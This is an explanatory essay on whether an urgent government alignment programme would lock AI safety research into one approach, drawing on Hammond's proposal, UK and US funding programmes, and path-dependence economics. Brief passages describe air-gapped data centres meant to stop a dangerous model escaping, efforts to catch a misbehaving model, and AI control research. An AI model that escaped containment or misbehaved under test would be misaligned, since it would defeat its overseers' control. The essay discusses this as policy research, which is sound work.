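# Would a crash government programme for AI safety lock in the wrong approach?

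## What would a crash programme for AI safety be, and who wants one?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers the misuse of models, their theft and the testing of new systems. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute adds that methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Researchers are pursuing several approaches and disagree about which will work on stronger models. An approach here means a line of research with its own methods, assumptions and tests of success.

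A crash programme is a large, urgent, centrally directed research effort that pays extra to finish sooner. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2023, some people have argued that a government, normally the American one, should run a similar programme for alignment. Their proposal raises the old question of whether spending a lot of money quickly locks a field of science or technology into whichever approach was ahead when the money arrived.

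Size, urgency and central direction tend to come together, but any one of them could narrow a field on its own. If a new fund were several times larger than everything else in alignment, its choices would decide which posts exist, and therefore what doctoral students learn, even with no deadline or central direction. Size can also broaden a field, since a funder with enough money can pay for five approaches instead of picking one. A funder of any size that must show results in a year wants work that can start immediately. That favours approaches with trained staff, working software and something to measure, whether or not they will still work for stronger systems.

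Central direction puts the choice of approach in a single office. Some mistakes cancel out when many funders choose separately, but everybody on a single office's payroll repeats its mistakes, and the people who might have exposed them may have no money to do so. However, a single office can notice a neglected idea and pay someone to try it, which fifty separate funders may never do.

### Hammond's proposal

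Samuel Hammond, an economist, made the fullest early proposal in May 2023, first in an essay for Politico and a week later at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond started from a forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, where the expected arrival of "weak" artificial general intelligence, a single system that could match a typical college graduate on most tasks, had moved in two years from about 2040 to 2026. Hammond concluded that normal government processes, such as interagency reviews and comment periods, were too slow to prepare for it.

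The project would have five functions. It would bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would build high-security, government-owned data centres, cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside those facilities. It would give academic researchers testbeds for studying the insides of large models. And it would give the government a cloud platform for training its own models, partly to protect sensitive data and partly to hedge against corporate power.

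Hammond wanted to compel companies to join a joint venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or a civilian agency. A grading scheme borrowed from biological laboratories would sort AI work into green, orange and red tiers. Green work, which included nearly all existing products, would continue as before. Companies doing orange work, such as building models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Companies could do red work, which included the largest training runs, only in the government's own data centres. Hammond suggested computing power as a rough test of a training run's tier, and expected the threshold to fall whenever someone found a more efficient way to train.

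The Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in 2023 dollars, 120 times the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost, which was $200 million. Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to train models far beyond anything a company could then justify commercially. He wanted to learn what such models can do some years before they became cheap, and perhaps to catch a misbehaving one under controlled conditions. His safety programme would make AI more powerful in order to study it, and he admitted that it might create a superintelligence by accident. He contrasted it with calls for a pause, arguing that the original Manhattan Project had tried to master atomic weapons rather than slow their development.

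The plan bears on lock-in because much of the money would go to one approach, interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Hammond wrote that most of the new data centres would serve primarily as a "jobs program" for it. But evidence in the same essay shows that nobody could promise much from interpretability at the time. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and only about 1,000 of the explanations (a third of one per cent) accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. Hammond reasonably took this as a reason to spend more, because few researchers had access to large models or the computing power to test them, but a sceptic could just as fairly conclude that it was too early to build a workforce around the method.

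Hammond also worried that a government project would crowd out or duplicate the existing alignment groups, among them Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the teams inside the AI companies. He thought these groups should have a large say in the project's priorities, or even run it. This would protect the field's existing knowledge, but it would also hand the budget to whoever was leading the field in 2023, which is roughly how people who fear lock-in expect it to happen.

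### Building AI, using it, and making it safe

Hammond used the phrase "a Manhattan Project for X" despite calling it a cliché of American politics that seldom deserves the hype. Others have used the comparison to talk about getting powerful AI first, not about alignment. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article on nuclear analogies in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, includes two examples. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A government could carry out the commission's recommendation in full without funding any safety researchers.

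Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy, and that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether presidents with launch codes or company heads releasing models. The same caution applies to the director of a crash programme, though the consequences of a bad research decision take longer to appear.

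The closest thing the United States has to a national AI mobilisation is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science. By July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 federal agencies had joined, federal commitments had passed $5 billion, and the Department of Energy had selected 278 projects. The announcement lists 18 national challenges, which include paediatric cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computing and the design of nuclear weapon components, but not AI alignment.

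The Genesis Mission shows that the US government can quickly organise a large, centrally led AI research effort when a president wants one. It went from an executive order to billions of dollars in about eight months. The lack of a similar effort for alignment reflects officials' funding choices.

### What governments spend on safety research

Public spending on alignment is tiny by comparison, and the programmes differ in ways that matter more than their budgets do.

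Britain has the broadest programme. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, opened in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and grew to £27 million. Part of the money comes from charities and technology companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects, with an average grant of £450,000. The institute highlighted three to show the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A group of economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives and information to the rules under which AI systems operate. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method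 whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which they hope will make its outcome easier to predict. The three projects share almost no methods, so one could fail without causing the others to fail.

The Alignment Project is not permanent. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who left a secure job for one of these projects would have reason to worry.

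A second British programme, Safeguarded AI, has more money and a much narrower focus. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to back risky research. Under the plan described in ARIA's *Funded projects*, researchers first develop mathematical languages precise enough to describe some part of the world and specify safe behaviour in it. An AI system's controller then comes with a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check with little computation, showing that the controller meets the specification within that model of the world. The programme has £59 million, and much of the early money went to pure mathematics and the theory of programming languages. ARIA now describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems, and the current funding round is for cybersecurity. Several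 of the theory projects are labelled "closed", which may mean only that their grants ran out. Safeguarded AI is centrally directed, in that one agency chose and staffed a single approach, but it is neither rushed nor very large. The choice did not commit the field to that approach, because others were funding different work.

The American programme is AI Forge, which two federal research funders, the Pentagon's DARPA and the National Science Foundation, launched on 1 June 2026. The launch notice, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), gives the standard reason for public money, which is that companies neglect some of the most important problems because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. The programme's main page, also titled *AI Forge*, lists three areas of work, which are interpretability, AI control (trying to keep a system from doing harm even if its aims are bad) and adversarial robustness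 (a system's ability to withstand inputs that an attacker designed to make it fail). All three came from the administration's AI Action Plan, so the administration had set the range of approaches before any researcher applied.

AI Forge also works to short deadlines. Projects last 12 months, and the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million each, plus computing costs, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the site through which universities apply. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, and a council of government sponsors and others picks the winners after a pitch day. The site lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects. New calls should come about every six months, so the organisers can change direction regularly. But an idea that needs four years to show results will struggle to win a 12-month grant, and the best-known laboratory in a department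 will probably win the internal contest for its university's one slot. AI Forge therefore has some of the pressures that people fear from a crash programme, even on a very small budget.

The US government also tests new AI models, through a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, puts the centre's share of the 2026 budget at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the administration's 2027 request raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, while the request for NIST's laboratories as a whole falls by about 14%. The larger sum would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical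 and biological dangers, analysing Chinese models and promoting the adoption of American AI. This work is useful to the government, and some of it is safety work, but it would not show anyone how to align a system more capable than its makers.

Nobody is running a crash programme for alignment. The two British programmes together come to at most £86 million over several years, less than 1% of the $24 billion in Hammond's comparison. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is nearly 180 times what the administration wants for its testing centre.

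### Why the question is live

The testing centre is in poor shape. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted a few days in April and the next a few months. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear for its independence, while others think being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

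In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the centre to get at least $84 million a year, which would roughly match the British institute's budget. Congress is still negotiating the money for 2027, and the current stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

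On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in AI and the technology benefits Americans (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and its answers are due 120 days later, around the middle of February 2027 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has also commissioned a report on risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is where a recommendation on alignment research is most likely to appear, if there is one.

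In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies added to the pressure by signing a letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. The Institute for Progress found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, which leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to be complete by 2028. It judged the other two claims harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument.

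Although the signatories did not ask for a Manhattan Project, the institute's plan for turning "pacing" into policy would, if used, have most of the features of a crash programme. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move people and computing power out of the riskiest work and into other uses, including research to make further automation safer, such as alignment research. A small field would suddenly receive a large amount of resources, under time pressure and at the government's prompting, and someone would have to decide quickly which approaches got the computing power.

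People who worry about lock-in think that this decision would come too early. A hurried programme would probably back whichever approach was ahead, and people would then build careers, software and standards of success around it. If there were a better approach, the field might never pay anyone to look for it, or might find it too hard to switch by the time someone found it.

The opposing view is that the greater danger is governments doing too little. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) makes a version of this case about expertise, arguing that the government should start rebuilding it now. Applied to alignment, the argument is that a field funded by short grants has little to lose from a flawed programme, and that even a programme built on a second-best approach would train people and buy computers that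 a better approach could use.

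## How can an inferior technology win, and has it been shown to happen?

The idea that early money can decide which approach survives comes from economics. In the 1980s W. Brian Arthur and Paul David, both then at Stanford, argued that a market can settle on a worse technology even if everyone in it chooses sensibly. Arthur built a mathematical model, and David gave a historical example, the typewriter keyboard. Arthur's conclusion follows from his assumptions. It is harder to establish whether real markets meet those assumptions, and economists have argued about it since 1990.

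### Arthur's model

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Engineers dam the best rivers first, so each further hydroelectric dam costs more for the power it yields. But many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, because experience with using them leads to better designs. Economists call this increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) examines what happens when two such technologies compete for the same users. A later version, published in 1989, has more than 13,000 citations, according to Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

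Arthur began with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both, but by chance one side gets more drivers, others follow, and soon everybody drives there. The result might have depended on the timing of a traffic light or a dog running into the road, so it doesn't show that the winning side was better.

The model has two technologies, A and B, and a long queue of adopters. Each adopter has to choose when an old machine wears out, so they cannot wait. They take whichever technology has the higher payoff for them that day, and keep it. Half are R-types, who initially prefer A, and half are S-types, who initially prefer B. The payoff from a technology is a + r·n, where a is what the technology is worth to the adopter before anyone has used it, n is the number of people who have already adopted it, and r is the value that each past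 adoption adds.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

R-types prefer A at the start, so aR is larger than bR. For S-types, bS is larger than aS.

An R-type will choose B over A once B is worth more to it, that is, when bR + r·nB is greater than aR + r·nA. This happens when B's lead in adopters, nB − nA, exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Here aR − bR is the strength of the R-type's original preference for A, and r is the value it gets from each past adopter, so the threshold is the number of extra adopters B needs to outweigh that preference. By the same steps, an S-type will choose A over B once A's lead, nA − nB, exceeds (bS − aS)/s.

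In a survey of the debate, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example adapted from Arthur's 1989 article. Each of two types of adopter initially gets a benefit of 10 from its preferred technology and 8 from the other, and each past adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit. A lead of more than 20 adopters therefore outweighs the initial preference. If technology A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, A offers a greater benefit even to people who initially preferred B.

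As long as the lead stays between the two thresholds, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. To someone who knows everything except the order of the queue, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice, so it follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If the queue is long enough, the lead is certain to reach one of the thresholds, which are called "absorbing barriers" because the walk can reach them but never leave. Both types then choose the leader, and its growing lead makes it still more attractive. In this state, called lock-in, people keep choosing an option because of its past use, even if another would have served them better. The outcome is also path-dependent, since the same people arriving in a different order could have produced the opposite result.

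With constant returns, past adoptions don't change how attractive a technology is. R-types, who prefer A, always choose A, and S-types, who prefer B, always choose B, so the market ends up evenly split. With diminishing returns, whichever technology gets ahead becomes less attractive, which pushes the market back towards an even split. Early accidents fail to average out only with increasing returns.

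An example with invented numbers shows how a crash programme could affect such a market. Suppose the barriers are ten adoptions either side of zero, and let p(d) be the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next adopter moves the lead to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so p(d) is the average of p(d + 1) and p(d − 1). This means that p(d) rises in equal steps from 0 at −10 to 1 at +10, so p(d) = (d + 10)/20. If neither technology starts with a lead, each has a 50% chance of winning. If a government programme commits the first six adoptions to A, A's chance rises to 16/20, or 80%.

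This calculation doesn't depend on which technology would have turned out better in the long run, because adopters compare only what each offers when they choose. The head start also shortens the contest. From a level start, the walk takes 100 adoptions on average to reach a barrier (the product of the distances to the two barriers), but from a lead of six it takes 64. People therefore have less time to discover that they are backing the wrong technology.

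The effect of six adoptions depends on how attached people are to the technology they prefer. If the barriers were 100 adoptions away, the same programme would raise A's chance only from 50% to 53%. If they were six away, A would be certain to win. The barriers can also be at different distances. A's chance from a level start is the distance to B's barrier divided by the distance between the two barriers, so a technology is more likely to win if its supporters are harder to sway than its rival's.

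Increasing returns do not always end in lock-in. Arthur noted that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of experience run out and both payoffs level off. They can also coexist if they suit different conditions. Cotton manufacturers used ring and mule spinning machines side by side until the 1920s, because rings were efficient with a narrow range of cotton and mules could handle a wider one.

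### A better technology that starts badly

In the random-walk version, people disagree about which technology is better, so whoever wins, some of them would have preferred the other. Arthur used a different set of payoffs to show that everyone can lose. All the adopters are now identical, so the order of the queue makes no difference and chance plays no part. These are some of the payoffs in the 1989 table, as Puffert reproduces it:

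| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. The second would get 10.1 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has used B. Everyone after that faces the same choice with a wider gap. After 90 adoptions of A, the next person gets 19 from it, and nobody ever sees the 31 that B would have given after the same number of adoptions.

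Going by the table, the first hundred adopters collect a total of 1,495 if they all choose A, and would have collected 1,885, about 26% more, if they had all chosen B. But the first 30 would have been worse off with B, and nobody in the model can ask them to accept that loss or compensate them for it.

A sponsor who wants B to win could pay people to adopt it. If nobody has adopted either technology yet, the sponsor has to make up the difference between B's payoff and A's for the first 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63 in the table's units. B's payoff is then 10, the same as that of an unused A, and a slight further push would let B spread without help. If the sponsor arrives after 90 people have adopted A, B has to match a payoff of 19. That takes 50 subsidised adoptions and costs about 383, six times as much. As Arthur emphasised, small subsidies achieve nothing at that point, because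 they do not close the gap.

So the same arithmetic that makes an early programme dangerous also makes a slow starter easiest to rescue early. A sponsor can do this only if it knows the figures in the bottom row of the table before anyone has tried B, and much of the later dispute is about who could have known what.

Arthur suggested the steam car as a real example of a slow starter. In the 1890s steam, electricity and petrol were all possible ways to power a car. Petrol gained its decisive edge in America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. He was rightly cautious about such engineering claims, since steam cars never received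 the decades of development that petrol cars did. Almost every alleged case of lock-in is hard to settle for the same reason, because nobody knows how well the losing technology would have performed if it had been developed.

### David and the keyboard

The keyboard looked like a better case, because people had built and tested the rival. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a typewriter patent in October 1867. His machine's typebars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist couldn't see, and tended to jam when keys were pressed in quick succession. After a jam, every keystroke printed the same letter. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys from alphabetical order to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout, putting all the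 letters a salesman needed to type "TYPE WRITER" in one row.

QWERTY did not have much of a lead at first. The company was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and at the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors sold typewriters that could not jam because they had no typebars. Some of these used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY, just as better engineering removed the original reason for the layout.

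David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was from the start a method for Remington's keyboard. It created three conditions that David thought caused the lock-in.

The first is technical interrelatedness. A keyboard is worth more to an office if the typists it can hire have learned its layout, and learning a layout is worth more to typists if offices own machines that use it. Each side's choice depends on the other's, and nobody designed the system as a whole.

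This creates economies of scale. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave learners another reason to study QWERTY, and each trained typist gave offices another reason to buy QWERTY machines. The cost of using the system therefore fell as more people joined it. David compared the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding another ball of the same colour after each draw, so that early draws affect all later ones. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour eventually takes over, but nobody can predict which one.

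The third condition is quasi-irreversible investment, meaning investment that is hard to undo. A trained typist would have had to retrain to use another layout, whereas a manufacturer could change the keys at little cost. So manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, and by 1905 the main producers of typewriters without typebars were offering QWERTY as an option.

As evidence that this was a loss, David pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Its users held most of the world's speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He also said a single story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

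### What the critics demanded

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the QWERTY story before they challenged the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they argued that the claims for Dvorak's keyboard came from dubious experiments. The experiments they considered more reliable suggested that retraining a QWERTY typist would never pay, and ergonomic studies gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2% to 6%. They also showed that typists using other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, which undermined popular accounts that one early contest made QWERTY famous. By then journalists were using the keyboard to explain all sorts of things. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the critique published in Reason, gives examples from several newspapers, including the claim that Remington's layout was meant to slow typists down.

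Puffert, who helped David with the research in 1985 and generally sides with him, accepts much of this. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's explanation, which was that outside schools and manuals taught touch typing first on QWERTY. They replied in effect that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did so in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites a higher estimate of the loss from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, who puts QWERTY about 10% behind the alternatives. A 10% loss may not give an experienced typist a reason to switch, but it would matter more to someone learning to type if keyboards with the alternative layouts were available everywhere.

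Whether QWERTY began as a mistake is still disputed. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that it was a careful and efficient design for the machines of its day, and that the way its owners protected their intellectual property helped to hide why it worked so well. If they are right, Remington's head start came partly from good engineering. That would weaken the case for calling QWERTY's success an accident, though it would not make QWERTY the best layout for later machines.

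Liebowitz and Margolis criticised the theory in 1995 because Arthur's adopters cannot look ahead, talk to each other or do business with anyone who owns a technology. In a real market, an owner of technology B who understood the table above could sell it below cost to the first 20 or so customers and make the money back from later ones. Buyers could also agree to switch together. If a bad outcome leaves everyone poorer than they could be, somebody can profit by fixing it. The legal scholar Daniel Spulber makes a similar argument in *Unlocking Technology* and concludes that the idea of technology lock-in is likely to misguide public policy.

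Liebowitz and Margolis then divided path dependence into three degrees. First-degree path dependence does no harm. For example, a country may drive on one side of the road because of its history, but the other side would have worked as well. In the second degree, people regret the outcome, but either nobody could have known better at the time or changing it would not be worthwhile. In the third degree, people could have recognised and reached a better outcome, and doing so would have been worthwhile, but they failed to. Liebowitz and Margolis thought that only the third degree should trouble economists, and that nobody had proven an example of it.

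David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the critics had defined the problem so narrowly that cases would be rare. They required everyone to know that a change would leave them better off after paying all the costs of making it, and rational people in that position will already have changed. In his own work, and in Arthur's, lock-in means only that a system has entered a stable state that it will not leave without an outside shock. The state may be good, bad or as good as any other.

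David's more useful objection concerns timing. If escaping a poor standard would now cost a country more than it is worth, Liebowitz and Margolis would call keeping the standard efficient. But much of that cost exists only because of the earlier choice, and a different one might have avoided it. Coordinating before a standard exists also poses different difficulties from abandoning one later, since many of the future users are not there to consult. David thought this was why so much of what we call progress consists of patching things that others decided in haste, such as the old software that people spent money repairing before the year 2000.

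Liebowitz and Margolis ask the right question for someone deciding whether to replace a keyboard today. A government that has not yet started a programme is in a different position, because it can still avoid creating switching costs. Saying that nobody will find the programme worth undoing later would be a poor defence of starting it. However, David's reply does not remove the critics' other requirement, that someone could have told at the start which option was better. If nobody could, it is only hindsight to call the result an avoidable error.

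Arthur's argument requires less than his critics supposed. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the models apply where people have limited information, and people cannot be expected to take a better path they do not know about. The Santa Fe Institute's profile, *W. Brian Arthur*, still gives the modest version of his theory, in which the winner "need not be the best" and may owe its position partly to chance. Even if an inferior technology wins, it does not follow that customers or a government could have picked the right one.

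### Lock-in in the laboratory

Historical cases can't show what would have happened otherwise, so *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) used a laboratory experiment to test whether people would stay on a worse platform merely because it had come first. The experimenters decided which platform was worse, so nobody could dispute it.

Eighty people took part in markets of four, each with two participants of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. In every round, each participant chose one of two platforms. They earned more if members of the other type chose the same platform, and less if the other member of their own type did. In one version, after paying the platform's fee, each participant earned 9 points if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. Anyone who switched from the worse platform to the better one alone earned 1. David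 described this trap, in which everyone would like to move but nobody wants to move first.

In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, each market ran for 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the worse one, existed for the first five rounds, and then a competitor opened. Each participant played three sets of markets, which produced 60 contests in total. According to Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), every market tipped to a single platform, never the worse one. A high entry fee slowed the better platform, but it had 90% of the market four rounds after it appeared. When the worse platform was the newcomer, it attracted some people for about two rounds and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

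Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment at a Norwegian business school with the original software and instructions, and got nearly the same result. They then changed only one payoff, raising from 13 to 24 points, before the fee, what a player earned by having both members of the other type to themselves on the worse platform. In theory this should have made no difference, because the other player of the same type would gain by joining them and end the advantage. But players no longer coordinated on the better platform. Its share stayed below 30% through the last ten rounds, whereas with the original payoffs it had stayed above 80% from the ninth round on. Coordination also failed after a similar change to a second version of the game.

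But the participants had not locked themselves into the worse platform. In the final set of markets, 27% of them changed their minds from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs, and Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes. Their experiment is better evidence that coordination on the better platform is fragile than that people get stuck on the worse one. Opening the worse platform first did have a lasting effect. It made participants about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one. With the original payoffs, the effect was about 9 points, although that estimate is less certain.

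None of these markets included learning by doing, which drives Arthur's model, as Tom Bozzo (2009) objected in a blog post. The better platform was equally good throughout, whereas Arthur's technology B starts out worse and improves only if people use it. Bozzo thought it would be easy to choose payoffs of Arthur's kind that led quickly to lock-in. The participants also had nothing to unlearn and could change platforms every round, so David's third condition was missing too. Hossain and Morgan showed that four people can abandon a bad standard under the conditions where lock-in is least likely: the better standard is ready, everyone can see its payoffs, and a mistaken move affects only one round.

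A later experiment, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016), made the choices irreversible. It tested a standard model of how groups of users switch to a new technology, in which each person knows only their own reasons for wanting the change. Participants readily followed others who had switched, much as the model predicts, but they were more reluctant to go first than it predicts. A general switch therefore depends on the few who are willing to go first.

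### Four questions for a historical case

Many technologies have won after a head start, but few have been shown to be worse than the alternatives they beat. Four questions separate the serious cases from the rest.

1. **Did the winner have a head start?** It should have come from something other than being better, such as an early order, a famous sponsor or the accident of who was available.
2. **Was a better rival available?** Somebody should have built it, or there should be good technical reasons to think that equal development would have made it better. The size of the advantage matters as well.
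3. **Was the loss avoidable?** Someone must have been able to know enough, early enough, to choose differently at a reasonable cost. This includes the cheap chances at the beginning that David had in mind.
4. **Did it last?** Old equipment often stays in use until it wears out, and there is nothing puzzling about that. Lock-in should outlive the first generation of machines and the conditions that first made them sensible.

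The keyboard passes the first and last of these, subject to Galbraith and Kay's doubts. Its rival is only modestly better, and it is not clear that anyone in the 1890s could have identified it. The video recorder, another common example, does worse. Arthur suggested that VHS had beaten a rival format, Betamax, because rental shops stocked more films for whichever system had more users, and added tentatively that Betamax might have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis produced substantial evidence that it was not, since VHS tapes could hold a whole American football game and early Betamax tapes could not.

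Railway track shows that inefficiency can persist without anyone having made an avoidable mistake. George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's width, although many engineers would prefer a broader one if starting again. Puffert, who has studied the case in detail, attributes the worst inefficiency to the mixture of widths that other builders introduced, and thinks those builders could not have foreseen how their local lines would join up. Converting Spain's track, which is still wider than France's, would cost an estimated $5 billion.

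The strongest case in Puffert's survey is the small British coal wagon. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay heavy compensation. This had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century. By the early twentieth, according to the historian Peter Scott, larger modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. But a railway would have saved little until it had replaced a large share of the wagons, and it could not make the owners cooperate. The historian Van Vleck had defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited.

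Here a better rival existed, and the loss from not using it was large and visible for decades. Only the third question remains partly open, because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the property rights. The small wagons stayed in use until after the Second World War, when the government nationalised the railways and the mines and replaced the wagons.

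## Do research fields lock in the way technologies do?

Scientists choose their approaches in circumstances much like those of Arthur's adopters. A doctoral student picking a method looks at which ones already have supervisors, software, journals and jobs, and that depends on what earlier students picked. A method can therefore become more attractive with use, as QWERTY did. But crowding has a strong opposite effect, because scientists get credit for being first, and the thousandth person to take up a topic has less chance of a discovery than the tenth had. A field will lock in only if the advantages of using a popular approach outweigh the disadvantages of crowding.

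There is some direct evidence that early popularity matters. Yun, Kim and Jeong (2015), in *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution*, tracked scientific concepts through digitised English texts from 1800 to 2008. Concepts that just passed a certain rate of early adoption could last much longer than concepts that just missed it. Increasing returns would produce that pattern. The paper's model of the pattern also implies that ideas which spread slowly but widely tend to be stronger than ideas which spread fast. If so, popularity that a large budget produces quickly is weaker evidence of an approach's merit than popularity that took twenty years to build.

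### Where increasing returns could come from

The closest parallel to the typists is the way researchers are trained. Laboratories teach students the methods they already use, and those students become the people other laboratories can hire. A researcher who wants to use a different method must first learn it, and writes fewer papers in the meantime.

A field that relies on software is easier to leave than one that relies on expensive instruments, because anyone can download a rival's code. In biomedicine, a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000, as the economist Kyle Myers notes in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), and a laboratory that has bought one will look for questions it can be used to answer. Code also gives increasing returns, since it becomes more useful as more people use it and fix its faults.

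A benchmark, a shared test with a public score, becomes more useful each time researchers report a result on it, because they can compare new methods with more earlier results. Researchers whose method does badly on the test, or addresses something the test leaves out, have little to show in a table of results.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, survey studies of grant panels and find that the panels mark down novel proposals, mainly because a new line of work has no community of qualified judges. Journals and conferences can move faster, and some favour novelty, so a new approach may be accepted at conferences years before it is funded. This is a problem for a government programme, which would work mostly through grants.

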